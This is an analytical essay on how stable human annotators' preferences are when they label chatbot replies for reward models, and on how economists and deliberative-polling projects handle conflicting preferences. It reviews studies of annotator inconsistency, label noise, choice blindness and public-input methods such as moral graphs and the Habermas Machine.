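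The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request to be more harmful than the other. For example, they expected a question about the personal details a school keeps on its pupils to score higher than one about how it records grades. In their closer analysis, they count a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as consistent. The 35.7% figure was calculated with all 106 such answers counted as inconsistent.

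The other three pairs are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two requests in each were equally harmful.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm scores | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |

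In the reactor pair, one request was for a way to override the boron controls and ignore alarms to increase reactivity quickly. The other was for a plan to maximize power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator scored the first 100 and the second 0. Both requests are dangerous, though someone who knows little about reactors might mistake "maximize power" for an ordinary engineering goal.

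Nobody scored exactly the same request twice, so these figures don't show how much of a person's change in score came from the wording and how much from ordinary inconsistency. The averages are more informative. More than a fifth of annotators gave very different scores to the two app requests, but the differences went in both directions and the averages were a point apart. For the reactor requests, the average fell by 15 points when the wording changed.

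Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, with two pairs of requests and only 15 participants. About 13% of participants, or about two people, gave the requests in at least one pair scores 15 or more points apart.

### Forty-four scores that changed

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the message, the reply and the chatbot were the same. That left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points. They sorted these into their four categories based on the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, the subject and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

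| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

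These percentages describe 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores conflicted. The researchers acknowledge that such a sample cannot show how common each category is in general, so the result does not mean that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes.

The sorting is also partly circular. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries were classified as non-attitudes, which the paper presents as evidence that the categories capture something real. But one criterion for a non-attitude was that the content gave people nothing to have a preference about.

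Some of the conflicting scores may have simpler explanations. People in PRISM rated replies next to other replies, so a plain greeting may look better beside a rude one than beside a friendly one. Some identical replies may have appeared together on one screen, since the chosen chatbot answered each later message twice. At least four of the printed examples include a score of exactly 50, perhaps because some people left a slider at its midpoint.

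The 44 cases give little evidence that people's preferences are least stable on moral and political questions. Only four involved values, while 26 were pleasantries or questions of fact. This may be because many people type "Hello" and few ask the same political question twice. Still, it matters much less if a reward model learns nothing useful about greetings than if it learns nothing useful about abortion or self-harm.

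### Are inconsistent annotators more tolerant of harm?

The paper's most important claim for AI training is that removing inconsistent annotators changes which requests count as harmful. Since PluriHarms has no exact repeats, this part of the analysis needed another measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

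inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in random groups of her scores

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's scores within a theme vary as much as her scores overall. Annotators with below-average ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and the correlation between a person's ratio and her average score was -0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just noise, because less consistent annotators tend to take a more permissive view of harm.

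They then simulated panels of five annotators, counting a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The paper reports that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped this majority label for 18.6% of requests. According to an appendix, 17 labels changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. These figures match if there were about 150 requests and the 18.6% includes both sets of changes. In that case, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of labels.

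The limits of the scale could produce part of the link between consistency and strictness. If a request deserves a score of 95, a careless annotator can score it up to 95 points too low but only 5 too high, so carelessness will lower her average. But this can explain a 13-point gap only if most of the requests are very harmful. The average score across the 14 requests in the seven pairs was about 55, and someone who answered at random would average 50, only about 5 points lower.

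The scale's upper limit can also make strict annotators look more consistent. Suppose an annotator scores three violent requests at 50, 70 and 90, and three harmless ones at 0, 10 and 20. Her ratio for the violent theme is 0.31. A stricter annotator thinks each violent request is 40 points worse, but the scale stops at 100, so she gives 90, 100 and 100. Her ratio is 0.01, but it would be 0.13 without the limit. With a different mix of requests, the limit can raise the ratio instead, so the example shows only that the scale could have created some of the pattern.

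The measure has a more basic problem, because neither of these annotators has contradicted herself. It compares a person's scores for different requests on the same theme, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from severe ones will have a high ratio. The flipped labels show that the choice of annotators matters in panels of five, but not that the removed annotators would have changed their answers if asked again, or that the new labels are better.

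Companies could not easily screen out such annotators in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation, and lasting differences between annotators for only about a ninth.

### Asking again three days later

A direct test of stability is to show people the same pair of replies again later without showing them their first choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this as part of a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a person. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that used personal details, such as their job or tastes, and one that did not.

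Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (34 of 46 cases, or 74%) than when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29, or 59%).

These figures are as ambiguous as Converse's, because they could come from people who occasionally misreport a settled preference or from people who often choose at random. The sample is also so small that the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction.

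The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences. The model predicted people's choices in 72.8% of the 291 remaining pairs. This filtering probably gives cleaner labels, but it removes the cases that people found hard, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would predict those.

People seem steadier when they judge how similar two replies are. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight annotators rate similarity from 1 to 5 and repeated three pairs for each annotator. The annotators gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. But the repeats were in the same session, sometimes only 12 items after the original, so people may have remembered their answers. Judging similarity may also be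 easier than deciding which reply is better.

The annotators agreed much less with each other than with themselves. When they rated similarity in meaning, agreement between annotators was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can apparently each apply a different idea of "similar" consistently, as they can with "helpful".

### A stable average of hard-to-predict answers

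An average over many answers may be stable even if the individual answers are not. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, studied where people prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's reply. They used 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement in four positions, from before the reply to after it. Annotators compared the positions two at a time and could call a tie.

Ai and colleagues tested whether the results were stable by randomly dividing the conversations into two halves and comparing each half's estimates of how much people liked each of the four positions. After a standard correction for using half the data, the correlation for overall preference was 0.975 when the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" label and 0.966 when it did not.

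This is good evidence that the average ranking did not depend on which conversations the researchers used. It is weaker evidence that averaging overcomes unstable preferences, because nobody judged the same comparison twice. The researchers measured instability only in AI judges, which gave conflicting answers in 31% of cases on average when the two versions swapped places. They split the conversations, not the annotators, into halves, so the same people could contribute to both, and any bias they shared would appear in each. Each correlation also compares only four numbers, so a widespread dislike of advertisements at the top could raise it by itself.

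Individual choices were hard to predict. When people could choose A, B or a tie, the best model matched a person's answer to a single question only 51% of the time with the label and 56% without it. Those choices could still be stable if tastes differ between people or depend on the conversation.

A stable average preference can also change with how the options are presented. People liked unlabelled advertisements most when they appeared late in the reply, but preferred labelled ones to appear after the reply had ended. This seems reasonable because the label gives them new information, but it means that neither ranking of placements holds for advertisements in general.

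### Annotators who miss a swapped choice

Choice blindness experiments are another way to test how firmly people hold their preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiments with photographs and political surveys to AI feedback. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each pair. They then had to explain some of their choices on a new page that showed only one reply. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

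Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. In one case, a participant chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The participants had already chosen when the swap took place, and a company would train its reward model on that original choice, so the result does not mean that 91% of the labels were wrong. Wu argues that people who fail to object produce a corrupted training signal, but the swap does not change their original choice. The experiment shows that people remember their choices poorly, or are not committed enough to them to object. It would bear more directly on training if companies used the explanations as data, or asked annotators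 to confirm their choices on a page like the one in the experiment.

The explanations also suggest that many participants remembered something of their original choice. In 34.5% of cases, the explanation fitted the original reply better than the swapped one, and in only 21% did it clearly describe the swapped reply. Another 35.5% were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". AI models did most of this sorting, and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the reply was not the one they had chosen, so someone who noticed the swap but only criticized the reply would not count.

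Wu did not ask participants to choose again, so the study doesn't show whether the swaps changed their preferences, as swaps seem to have changed political attitudes. The study is more informative about the labels themselves, because participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, while guessing would match about half. Some of the mismatch may be disagreement between people, but it suggests that many of the pairs were close.

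### What happens when labels are wrong

Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, using 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Wu reversed the labels on some of the pairs, trained two reward models on the result and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs. One model had 86 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the other had 2 billion.

Randomly reversing labels narrowed the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the small model and about 33% for the larger one. The small model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, when the labels contain no information.

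The Bradley-Terry model helps to explain why. If a share s of labels is reversed at random, and annotators pick reply A with probability p, the share of labels that favour A becomes:

s + (1 - 2s) × p

Suppose annotators pick reply A over reply B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 between the two replies' scores. Randomly reversing 20% of the labels lowers A's share to 74% and the gap to about 1.05, but A still scores higher. Given enough labels, random errors that reverse fewer than half of them make the model less confident without changing which reply it ranks higher.

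A smaller gap can still matter, because training data are limited and noise can hide it more easily. Wu tested this by generating 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and taking the reply that each reward model scored highest. The more labels were wrong, the less the selected replies improved on a random pick, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the selected replies were no better than a random pick. Yet the faulty reward models' own scores for the selected replies kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress.

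The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu reversed the 30% of labels for which an existing reward model's scores for the two replies were furthest apart, and separately the 30% for which they were closest. The table shows how often the small model then ranked a pair of replies differently from a model trained on the original labels.

| Labels reversed | Test pairs ranked differently |
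|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, with the largest gaps | 23% |
| 30%, with the smallest gaps | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Errors on close pairs did almost as much damage as making all the labels random. People are most likely to be unsure about close pairs, but Wu reversed every label in that group, which is not what unsure annotators do. Someone with no preference between two replies will pick each of them about half the time. To reverse all the labels, annotators would have to be consistently wrong about close pairs, for example because they all favoured the longer reply when they couldn't decide. The experiment shows how harmful such a shared bias could be, but not whether annotators have one.

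### Does the noise average out?

The usual defence of current practice is that inconsistencies cancel out over many judgements. This does not require companies to ask each person many times, because a reward model learns from thousands of different pairs, and errors on one pair can cancel errors on similar ones. Wu cites earlier work by Shen and colleagues, who found that reward models coped with random errors in up to 30% or 40% of labels. The app requests in PluriHarms and Wu's random reversals are also consistent with this defence.

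Its supporters can add that a weak preference is still information. If someone picks A over B three times out of four, a reward model can learn that A is slightly better for her. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, as long as the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. They object when the variation comes from features the model should not learn, such as the wording of a request or the order of the replies.

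Inconsistency may even be reassuring if it is greatest when two replies are almost equally good, because choosing the slightly worse one makes little difference and the best estimate of the gap in quality is close to zero. But a choice can also be hard because a lot is at stake on both sides. A reply that discusses suicide openly may help one reader and harm another, and an annotator who finds the choice difficult can still think it matters. Harm labels raise a similar problem, because a small change in the average rating can move a request across a cut-off.

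The defence fails for errors that most annotators share, such as the effect of the wording on scores for the reactor requests. The effects of screen layout and AI suggestions are better documented. Developers could try to model such errors instead of averaging over them, for instance by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that this still treats someone with no view and someone swayed by the wording as differing only in how noisy their answers are. A model that gives both answers less weight may lose useful information from the second person, when it would have been better to change the question.

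Averaging many people's answers greatly reduces random inconsistency but does little to remove a bias they share, and retest figures cannot show how much of each there is. If people repeat 68% of their answers, the rest may have changed at random or because something about the replies influenced everyone.

It is also unclear how much any of this affects the chatbots people use. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, would improve a reward model. Wu's two reward models were smaller than commercial ones, which typically have 7 billion parameters or more, and the larger tolerated about twice as many wrong labels as the smaller. Wu used them only to select replies, not to train a chatbot. None of these studies measured how consistently the annotators behind a current commercial model repeat their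 choices. To test whether instability matters in practice, a developer could train two otherwise identical chatbots, one with the unstable labels and one without, and see whether people notice a difference.

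## When a person's answers conflict, which one should count?

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to give up her job to look after her father. Reply A is warm and tells her to take her time. Reply B is cooler and explains what pay and pension she would lose and how to ask for unpaid leave. An annotator who sees the replies side by side picks A. On another day, she scores each reply separately from 1 to 7, giving A a 5 and B a 6. She pays attention both times, and neither reply contains a mistake.

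When an annotator's answers conflict, a company training a reward model could use either one, discard both, or ask the annotator for more. Economists face the same problem, because they usually judge policies by whether people get what they prefer.

### Keeping only the rankings that never change

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose trusting a person's choices only where those choices agree with each other. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions", such as the order of the options or an arbitrary number shown beforehand, which may affect a choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

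For the annotator, the response mode is an ancillary condition. The theory covers choices, so we assume that the company will send the woman whichever reply the annotator rates higher. The annotator then chooses B when she rates the replies separately and A in the other format, so under the theory neither ranks above the other. That doesn't mean she finds them equally good, since a slightly improved A might still lose when she rates them separately.

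The rule still leaves many usable comparisons. If a third reply blames the woman for her father's illness, the annotator will presumably reject it in every format, so both A and B rank above it. The rule also works when answers depend on an arbitrary starting point. In the noise experiment, people asked for about 40 or 60 cents depending on the amount they had first considered. For someone who would give both answers, hearing the noise for 70 cents is clearly better than not hearing it, and hearing it for 30 cents is clearly worse, but the rule doesn't settle which is better at 50 cents.

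Rankings made this way can never be circular. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. If the person had to choose from all three, she could not choose B when A was available, C when B was, or A when C was, so she could not choose any of them. But she does choose one, so at least one of the three rankings must be false.

The drawback is that considering another format can remove a ranking but never add one. Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices might conflict so often across all conceivable situations that they would be almost useless as a guide. They therefore let the analyst leave out situations that confuse or manipulate people. That would exclude Roper's double-negative question, but the annotator was not confused. One analyst might leave out her comparison because users see one reply at a time, while another might leave out her ratings because she had nothing to compare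 B's detail with.

Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute about self-control, in which someone chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people trust the earlier choice because it was made away from temptation. Others trust the later one because they think people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. Choices alone cannot settle that dispute. The rule identifies where a person's choices no longer provide guidance, but the company still has to decide what to do about A and B.

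### Learning from people who don't switch

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, look for guidance in other people's answers. In their example, 40% of a company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out to refuse. As in the disease problem, the gap between the groups is the share who switch, provided the default never pushes anyone the other way. So 25% go along with the default, and the other 75% would make the same choice under either default. About 53% of these consistent customers (40 out of 75) want to share their data.

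The method works even if each person answers only once, as long as people are assigned to a format at random. Suppose 60% of annotators favour A when they compare the replies, but only 30% do when they rate them separately. If comparing never moves anyone from A to B, then 30% favour A in both formats, 40% favour B in both, and 30% favour A only when comparing. Among the 70% whose answer stays the same, 43% favour A, so the majority favours B.

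This result doesn't directly cover the annotator who picked A and rated B higher, because she is one of the people who switch. To include her, the company has to assume that people who switch want the same things as people who don't. Goldin and Reck expect that assumption to fail in many applications. In a study of workplace pensions, they found that how easily the default swayed employees was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol. Similarly, annotators who have cared for a parent might have firmer opinions and also want more practical detail. Relying on the consistent annotators would then overstate support for B.

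One remedy is to group people by age, education and so on, and assume that within each group, those who switch resemble those who don't. Another is to change how easily people are swayed without changing what they want. An experimenter could have some annotators memorize a ten-digit number before answering and see whose answers change. Without such evidence, the company can conclude only that between 30% and 60% of all annotators prefer A. The more the format affects people's answers, the wider this range is and the more the company needs to narrow it.

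Even when two formats give the same overall result, it can mislead if switching formats moves people's answers in opposite directions. Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 40 favour A only when comparing, another 40 favour A only when rating, and 20 always favour B. B wins by 60 to 40 in both formats, yet as many as 80 people might really want A. This case is extreme, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption that everyone whose answer changes with the format moves in the same direction.

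Goldin and Reck also assume that people who answer consistently are right about what they want. If annotators favour long replies both when comparing them and when rating them, their answers will agree, and the method will treat the bias as a preference.

### Looking for the choice without the mistake

A more ambitious approach is to work out what the annotator would choose if she made no errors. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized "nudges", describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

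This works well when someone has made an identifiable mistake. Energy companies sometimes sell the same product at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely assume they would rather pay less. Similarly, if A had given the woman false information about unpaid leave and the annotator had missed it, the company could point out the error and ask again.

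Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that many conflicts are not like this. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a mug typically valued it at $7.12 when asked to sell it. Others, who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, typically valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

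To test the idea of an error-free choice, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much the fruit would benefit his health. But if his values don't determine how much pleasure is worth how much health, he can't work out which is better by reasoning. He still feels drawn to the more prominent item and makes no reasoning error by taking it, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

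Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a chooser with complete and consistent preferences whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. They see no reason to think everyone has one. Rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do, and correcting someone's errors may leave her with no preference in some cases.

The annotator may have such a gap. With unlimited time, she could work out how much comfort A would give and how much money B might save, but she would still have to decide how much comfort is worth. She might lean towards A when she reads the two side by side and notices how cold B sounds, and towards B when she reads them separately, without necessarily being mistaken either time.

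*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a reply to this criticism, argues that purification does not need an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons). This answers the charge of implausible psychology well, but it helps less with the annotator, because her attitudes could fit together equally well if she settled on A or on B. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement between such approaches to the assumption each uses to infer what is good for people from their behaviour. Some assume that a person's real preferences do not depend on the context, and others defer to the person as a sovereign consumer.

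### Building an answer worth having

If the annotator doesn't already have a ranking, the company could help her make one. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, recommended this for surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature. They wanted survey designers to work like architects, who build a defensible value, rather than archaeologists, who dig up an existing one.

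Their argument holds even if people have some values. In an earlier experiment, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people judge how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, compared with a standard loss of money. The standard was $1 million for some people and $10,000 for others. Both groups ranked the causes in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94 between their average answers. But they also rated each death at nearly the same multiple of the standard they were given. A death from alcohol was 0.91 times as serious as the $1 million loss and 0.89 times as serious as the $10,000 loss, which makes it worth either $910,000 or $8,900. People seem to have had steady views about which deaths were worse, but no fixed dollar value for each death.

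Answers to a question about money can also hide a strong view. Gregory and colleagues cite a study of air quality in which 35% of people would not name an amount they would pay, or said zero, while reporting strong values on other scales. Some people may refuse because they think the polluter should pay, so it would be a mistake to count them as having no view.

Their alternative replaces the single question with a series of smaller ones. To value the damage from a pollutant in Lake Michigan, for example, an analyst would meet three to ten groups with different interests, each with three to seven members, and ask what matters to them. Scientists would supply the facts. The groups might list the beauty of the shore, human health and jobs in fishing, and the analyst would find a measure for each, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach. People would then score the possible outcomes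 from 0 to 100 on each measure and weight the measures by importance. The analyst would add up the weighted scores, convert the total to dollars using something with a known price, and check how much the total changes when the weights change.

The analyst also checks the answers against each other. If someone says one change matters twice as much as a second, and the second four times as much as a third, the analyst asks whether the first matters eight times as much as the third.

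The company could try this with the annotator. Suppose she gives A 90 for comfort and 40 for practical help, and B 50 for comfort and 80 for practical help. If w is the weight she puts on comfort, the totals are:

A = 90w + 40(1 - w)

B = 50w + 80(1 - w)

A scores higher than B if w, the weight on comfort, is above 0.5. With a weight of 0.6, A scores 70 and B scores 62, and with a weight of 0.4, A scores 60 and B scores 68. The conflict between the respondent's two answers is now a question about how much comfort matters to someone in the woman's position. If the respondent gives a weight of about 0.6 however the analyst asks, the company has a reason to prefer A. If her weight varies between 0.4 and 0.6 depending on how the analyst asks, she still has no ranking of the two replies, and reporting a single number would hide that.

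Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the architectural comparison by proposing a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults when people construct preferences. They added that the right code depends on the purpose, such as designing something or predicting what people will do. If the company wants to predict which reply users will like, an hour spent weighing comfort against practical help could make the annotator less typical of those users. Her considered answer may be the better guide if the company wants to decide how a chatbot ought to treat people in distress.

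There is little evidence that the code works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports a trial with only two participants, both managers of oyster habitats, who learned the methods on a familiar decision before using them on a real one. Their answers seemed free of the prominence effect that appeared in the road safety choices.

Helping people construct their values also gives the analyst a lot of influence. In the lake example, Gregory and colleagues suggest going back to groups that disagree and asking whether they would accept small changes that bring their totals closer together. Agreement reached that way may be useful, but the analyst helped produce it. A stable answer afterwards doesn't show that the person held it all along, because in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, making repeated choices was enough to stabilize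 people's preferences.

### Turning talk into a record

Several projects use discussion to help people form a view, sometimes with a chatbot in place of the analyst. They differ most in what they produce, which may be a percentage, a list of rules, a map of values or a model that predicts one person's judgements.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public answers an ordinary survey twice. Between the two surveys, participants meet to read balanced briefing materials, talk in small moderated groups and question experts. In 2019, the project America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered American voters for a long weekend on five national issues. Afterwards, supporters of different parties were closer together in their views on many policies. A control group answered the same questions without attending, so the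 organizers could separate the effect of the event from changes in the wider public.

Fishkin argues that the second survey deserves weight because it shows what the public would think under good conditions for considering an issue. Like purification, this raises the question of whether people have one answer that good conditions would bring out. After such a weekend, the annotator might prefer A or B depending on whose story about a sick parent she heard.

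In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The organizers kept statements with broad support across groups of people who voted differently, and reworded them as principles. They then trained a model to judge its own replies by those principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing list of principles. In tests of language and mathematics, the new model did as well as one trained on Anthropic's list, and it showed less social bias.

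Those tests show that a company can train a working model on rules from the public, but not how well the rules represent what people think. Participants voted on one another's statements but didn't discuss them. The annotator could agree that a chatbot should comfort people and also that it should give practical advice, and her votes would not show which matters more to her when a reply can't do both.

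In 2025, OpenAI sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible replies to prompts on contested subjects and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with those a model produced by following the Spec, and changed the Spec in some places where the two differed. This process is closer to a survey that asks for reasons than to a deliberation. It would record the annotator's preference for A, because she would see the replies together. It would not record her higher rating for B unless she mentioned it in her explanation.

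Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to record the reasons themselves. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes their trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including one from a girl considering an abortion. Each participant told a chatbot how an AI should respond, and the chatbot asked follow-up questions until it could write a "values card" describing what the participant thought deserved attention in that situation. Participants then read stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The resulting "moral graph" has arrows from each value to those that participants judged wiser for a particular situation.

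Unlike a single score, a moral graph could help with the annotator's conflict. She might say that someone in shock needs comfort first, while someone who has begun to plan needs figures. Her two answers would then be compatible because they suit different readers, and the company would know when to use each kind of reply. But the graph can't help if she still has no view about the woman who wrote the original message. In the trial, 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if others had not judged their value the wisest. But people can be satisfied with a process and still have picked up their values from the chatbot that interviewed them.

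Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in 2024, writes a statement for a group. Each member writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses those predictions to select the best. The members criticize the winning draft, and the system revises it. Across experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

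### A chatbot that asks what respect means

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a system that holds a reflective dialogue with one person and then tries to predict that person's judgements. In the first of two studies, 21 people in Canada watched a simple game in which four characters each own an orchard. They decided whether one of the characters was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples.

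Each participant first commented on a few contrasting examples. A language model listed features the person seemed to be relying on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others that might matter. The participant said whether each feature was important and could revise the earlier comments. The participant then answered a question about the example for which the system's prediction was least certain. Finally, another language model used the whole conversation to judge new examples. The conversation averaged about 16 minutes.

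Blair and colleagues tested the system by having participants label 50 examples and comparing its predictions with those of a similar model that had the person's explanations but no reflective conversation. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Study | With reflective dialogue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect in the orchard game (21 people) | 68% | 59% |
| Moral Machine dilemmas (9 people) | 65% | 53% |

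The system did best where people disagreed. Participants used 12 different features between them to judge respect. One person used a single feature, three used seven each, and only one pair used the same set. In the orchard game, a conventional model trained on everyone's labels together did no better than chance. Conventional models had an advantage on the Moral Machine dilemmas, where people agreed more. Simple ones were right 77% to 79% of the time, but they had 30 labelled examples from each person, while the dialogue system had only six.

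These figures show that the conversation helped predict how people would label the examples, but not that they would have labelled them the same way without it. Participants gave their labels straight after the dialogue, and Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" some people's definitions of respect. If the system persuaded someone that collecting rubbish is respectful, and she labelled the examples accordingly, it would be predicting a view it had helped to create. The study had no comparison group that labelled the examples without the dialogue.

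Some evidence suggests that people's existing views limited the chatbot's influence. Seven of the 21 people in the orchard study took the extra round of reflection meant for those whose view had changed, compared with one of the nine who judged the Moral Machine dilemmas. Some participants told the interviewers that their rules had stayed the same. Blair and colleagues argue that reflection helps even people with fixed opinions, because it leads them to explain themselves more fully. That is plausible, but the groups are too small to show whether people explained their views better or changed them.

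*Dynamic Surveys* (Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that brings a similar conversation into ordinary surveys. The 93 students in the test suggested topics for a careers workshop or described gaps in their courses. After each student answered an open question, a language model wrote a follow-up. One student complained that some courses were outdated and, in reply to a follow-up about which ones and what should replace them, named the courses on AI and language processing. Meanwhile, the model sorted everyone's answers into themes, which students then rated and ranked.

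The follow-up turned a vague complaint into a usable suggestion, though the student may have chosen those courses only because they were asked for names. The model writes the themes as answers arrive, so what later students rate depends partly on who answered first and how the model summarized their answers. Participants said they gave more thoughtful answers than in traditional surveys, but only 44 of the 93 filled in the questionnaire about their experience, and people can enjoy a survey without answering it more accurately.

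### Did the conversation find the view or make it?

Participants in these methods can be influenced by the chatbot or moderator, by the statements and replies they see, and by each other. Each method reduces some of these influences but not others.

A chatbot that suggests what might matter to someone can remind her of a consideration she would endorse, or lead her to adopt an idea that wasn't hers. Annotators who reviewed labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama tended to move towards the suggestions they saw, so chatbots that draft people's values might influence them in the same way. Participants can correct the card that the moral graph's chatbot writes about their values, but people in choice blindness experiments often accepted and defended opinions they had never given. A participant's approval of the card is therefore weaker evidence of her values than it seems, particularly if the chatbot's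 version is more fluent than her own.

Preset options and statements influence answers in a less visible way. In OpenAI's exercise, people could rank only the replies they were given, and Moral Machine users could not tell the car to ignore age. Polis partly avoids this by letting people add statements, although the organizers of Collective Constitutional AI supplied some initial statements and decided which contributions to leave out. The annotator might have preferred a third reply that was both warm and practical. In that case, her conflicting answers about A and B would reflect the options she was given more than her own views.

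Groups could also push people towards the majority or towards more extreme positions. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn looked for these effects in 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more uniform or more extreme, or to move towards the views of socially advantaged members. This is reassuring about deliberative polls, which have trained moderators, balanced materials and private questionnaires, but it is little evidence about groups without those protections. People using the Habermas Machine wrote separately, which removed the pressure of a face-to-face argument. Their positions still moved closer together, and support for the majority's position grew.

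That convergence did not happen when people exchanged opinions directly, so the machine's statements seem to have contributed. They may have helped people see what they already had in common, or they may have supplied a well-written compromise that was easy to accept. Either would produce more agreement at the end of a session.

It would help to know whether people still endorse the result after the conversation ends. Some of the best evidence comes from America in One Room, whose organizers contacted participants and the control group again about a year later. The two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and in how they had voted, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. The weekend's effect on voting lasted, but that does not show that participants kept each of the policy views they had reached. Blair and colleagues did not ask their participants again,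 and the approval figures for the moral graph come from people who had just taken part.

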